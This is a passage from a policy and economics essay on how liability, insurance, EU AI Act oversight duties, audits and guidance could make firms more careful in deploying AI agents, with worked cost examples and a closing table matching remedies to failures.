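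Contracts can undo some of this. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms, like the disclaimers mentioned earlier, give the provider less reason to improve the agent. Halving the account-changes agent's error rate would prevent $2.50 of harm on each unreviewed task, but the provider would gain only if customers could tell that its agent was more reliable and would pay more for it.

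### Insurance for firms with shallow pockets

Liability would not lead the payments firm described earlier to buy the $300,000 safeguard. The firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, but it has only $50 million to lose, so halving the risk would save it only $25,000 a year.

A firm with full insurance also pays for the rest of the loss, through its premium. The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost, assuming for simplicity that the premium equals the insurer's expected loss.

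| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | $325,000 |
| Full insurance, premium falls with the risk | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Full insurance, premium stays the same | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |

The firm buys the safeguard only if doing so lowers its premium by more than $300,000, or 60% of the reduction in expected loss. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, insurance makes the firm slightly more careless, because it removes the firm's original $25,000 incentive to be careful. Making the firm pay the first part of any claim would not help much, because it has only $50 million to pay with, so this could restore at most that $25,000 incentive.

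The table also shows that going without insurance costs the firm $50,000 a year, while the cheapest insured option costs $800,000. The firm would not choose full insurance unless the law required it. Requiring it would also address the other problem in the example, in which the agent earned the firm only $400,000 a year and society was better off without it. A firm that had to spend $800,000 to run such an agent would switch it off.

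Insurers are moving away from covering AI. Firms have often relied on "silent" cover, where an old policy doesn't mention AI but may still pay for the harm it causes. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries, damaged property and some other claims, such as defamation. Financial losses like the payments firm's would normally fall under other policies, but National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to those too.

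Insurers do not have to use the new wording. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so yet (AI Central, *The coverage gap*). WR Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers' interest in exclusions was growing in August (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Two months later, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

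An insurance exclusion can make a rich firm more careful, because the firm must now pay for harm that its insurer used to cover. It has much less effect on a firm that can't pay. If the payments firm had no insurance when it caused the $1 billion loss, the victims would recover at most 5% of it.

Insurers worry most that one fault could hit many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of claims from the failure of a widely used model. If 1,000 firms like the payments firm shared one fault, an insurer covering them all could owe $1 trillion. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a panel in Washington in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the US nuclear industry's.

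An agent's risk is also difficult to price. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer cannot set a premium from the AI model's name alone, because the same model may be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a payments system. They propose pricing each job from the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions, with extra weight on irreversible actions. In a simulation of 25,000 jobs, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. A payments firm that pays too little for its risk would be likely to skip the safeguard.

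These figures are less impressive than they look. Insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses with their own rules. On 5,000 records of coding agents, their risk score ranked a failed job above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stress that even accurately priced insurance moves a loss from the customer to the insurer without preventing it. But on 1,000 coding records, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% when the same score also triggered a review or a restricted test environment.

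The method works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. If insurers adopted it, a firm that wanted cover would first have to remove the functions and permissions its agent did not need, as OWASP recommends.

### Requiring a person to check

The law can also require human oversight directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any system the Act classes as high-risk, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to trained staff with enough authority. High-risk uses include decisions about hiring and creditworthiness, but an agent that only edits customer accounts may not be covered.

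The duties for these uses were to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Similar duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will start on August 2, 2028.

If such a duty applied to the firm handling account changes, dropping the clerk would still save it $1.10 a task, or $1.1 million over a million tasks. If the regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $11 million to outweigh that saving.

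But the firm has a cheaper option than breaking the law. It could keep the clerk but cut the time for reviewing each change from three minutes to ten seconds, so a review would cost 11 cents. Suppose the clerk then catches 3% of errors. After subtracting the few losses this prevents, the firm spends about 7 cents a task to appear compliant, compared with $1.10 for a proper review. Society gains only 4 cents a task instead of $1.00. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial provided this kind of human check.

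*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) makes the same objection to Article 14. A regulator can see that a firm assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would notice a mistake. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The European Commission recognises part of the problem in its draft guidelines, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn its output.

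Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, suggests that contracts could reveal whether oversight is real. A supplier would promise to pay if its work failed, and a supplier whose reviewers caught little could not afford to make the promise. The payment has to be large enough to make up for failures the client can't prove, so on a $100,000 job where the client could prove only half of all failures, the supplier would have to promise $200,000. The supplier would also need the money to pay, and courts would have to enforce a payment of twice the actual loss, which US courts would not do in Bauer's model. He knows of no court that has yet accepted preserving human oversight as a reason to enforce such a payment.

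A more direct test would be to plant known errors in the work that reviewers check and count how many they catch. A regulator could then set a minimum catch rate instead of checking whether the firm employs a reviewer. Below a catch rate of 40%, the clerk in the example isn't worth the cost even to society. The test would therefore also show when a firm should replace human review with something better.

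### Audits, disclosure and guidance

Audits help with risks that outsiders can't see. In the earlier two-firm game, the penalty had to exceed $30 million when a careless firm had a one-in-ten chance of being caught. An audit that caught half of the careless firms would lower that threshold to $6 million, which a firm could more easily pay and a court might be more willing to impose. Published audits can also show a firm that its competitor still checks its agent, which gives the firm less reason to fear being undercut.

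Burnat and Davidson explain why the design of the audit matters. In their model, an AI vendor produces just enough documentation to satisfy its customers' purchasing rules but does too little to prevent harm, because documentation costs less. They call this "proxy compliance". In their worked example, making it easy to change vendors still left a 27% chance of harm, and adding independent audits lowered it to zero. The exact zero depends on the values they chose, but the fall has a more general reason, which is that the vendor controls much of the evidence its customers see and an independent auditor doesn't have to rely on it.

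In practice, auditors are often not fully independent. Burnat and Davidson cite research showing that companies may negotiate which data an auditor sees, what it measures and what it can publish. They also find that reporting incidents to a regulator helps because it provides evidence the vendor does not control.

Illinois and California have both passed laws on AI audits. California's law, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. That requirement would not cover the account-changes firm or the payments firm.

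The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on September 29, is broader in scope but has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can withdraw if it finds the auditor inconvenient, so the accord changes its incentives only if breaking a public promise would lose it customers, staff or political goodwill. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study that found widespread partial compliance with AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, and some reporting that amounted to marketing.

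Firms lose nothing by ignoring official guidance, at least at first. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies published a paper on AI agents, and the discussion paper from Singapore appeared the same month. Such papers can save a small firm the expense of working out sensible limits for itself. They may also matter in court, where a victim can argue that a firm was negligent to ignore well-known advice. Banks have a further reason to take guidance seriously, since their supervisors may ask whether they follow it.

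Congress may go further. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes a bill that would set federal standards so that businesses can see and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. This would help a firm that doesn't know what its agents are doing, but not one that knows and profits from it.

### The case against intervening

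A rule that prevents harm can also prevent something useful. If regulators had required an operator in every driverless car, Waymo might never have expanded a service that injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers did. In the account-changes example, if the agent's error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, each review prevents only $1.50 of harm and still costs $2, so a law requiring the clerk to review every change would waste $500,000 over a million tasks.

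Rules can also keep firms using today's methods when better ones appear. The automated checker in the earlier example left society 45 cents per task better off than the clerk did, but a firm required to use a person could not switch to it. Liability avoids this problem, because a firm that pays for its errors can prevent them however it likes.

Audits and paperwork cost small firms more per task. A $200,000 audit adds 20 cents per task at a firm that handles a million tasks a year, but $4 at a firm that handles 50,000, which is twice the cost of having the clerk review every task. Large firms may therefore welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A regulator could reduce this advantage by exempting agents that can do little damage. Exempting all small firms would be a mistake, because a small firm like the payments company can cause a very large loss.

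Business groups make a similar argument about liability. In the Tesla case, the US Chamber of Commerce and others told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have money at stake, and both could be right, depending on the size of the award. Damages well above the harm a firm causes can lead it to pay for reviews that cost more than they save, as in the earlier example, or to abandon an agent that does more good than harm.

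Lawmakers have taken these objections seriously. In 2024 Colorado passed the first general state law on AI, and its governor said as he signed it that it might hamper innovation. The state has since replaced it with a narrower law on important automated decisions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). California, by contrast, barred employers in September 2026 from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's chamber of commerce complained of undefined standards. The word "solely" is indeed hard to apply, because a manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends is involved in the decision but may not be making it.

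### Which rule for which failure?

No single policy addresses every reason a firm might give an AI system too much autonomy, and most of the evidence that each policy works comes from other industries.

| Why the firm is careless | What would change its choice | What could defeat the remedy | Closest evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people bear the harm | Liability | Victims don't notice, can't prove it or don't sue | Injuries fell when US states stopped employers dismissing workers who claimed compensation |
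| The firm can't pay for the worst loss | Compulsory insurance, with premiums that follow the risk | Insurers can't measure the risk, or one fault hits everyone | Theory and simulations |
| Careful firms lose business to careless ones | A duty or penalty that applies to every competitor | Nominal compliance | US nuclear plants did not become less safe when they had to compete under a common regulator |
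| Nobody outside can see the risk | Independent audits and incident reports | The firm controls the evidence, or nobody can act on it | California suspended Cruise's permits after learning that its car had dragged a pedestrian |

Some remedies work only in combination. An audit of the payments firm might reveal the danger, but the firm would still have only $50 million to lose, so someone would also need the power to order it to stop or to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance would need something like an audit, because an insurer has no basis for lowering the premium if it cannot check whether the firm has bought the safeguard.

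It is still unknown whether any of these instruments has made firms more careful with AI agents. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the EU's oversight duties have not begun. The banks' restrictions show that firms can respond quickly, but the banks were reacting to an accident at another company.

Insurers' exclusions for AI may offer the first good test of whether liability makes firms careful. Some firms will lose their cover months before similar firms do, only because their policies come up for renewal earlier. If it does, those that lose cover early should start checking more of their agents' actions before the others do, and the difference should be smallest among firms with few assets. Researchers would need records of how much each firm checks. Some insurers have begun asking applicants about their use of AI, so they could collect this information at renewal.
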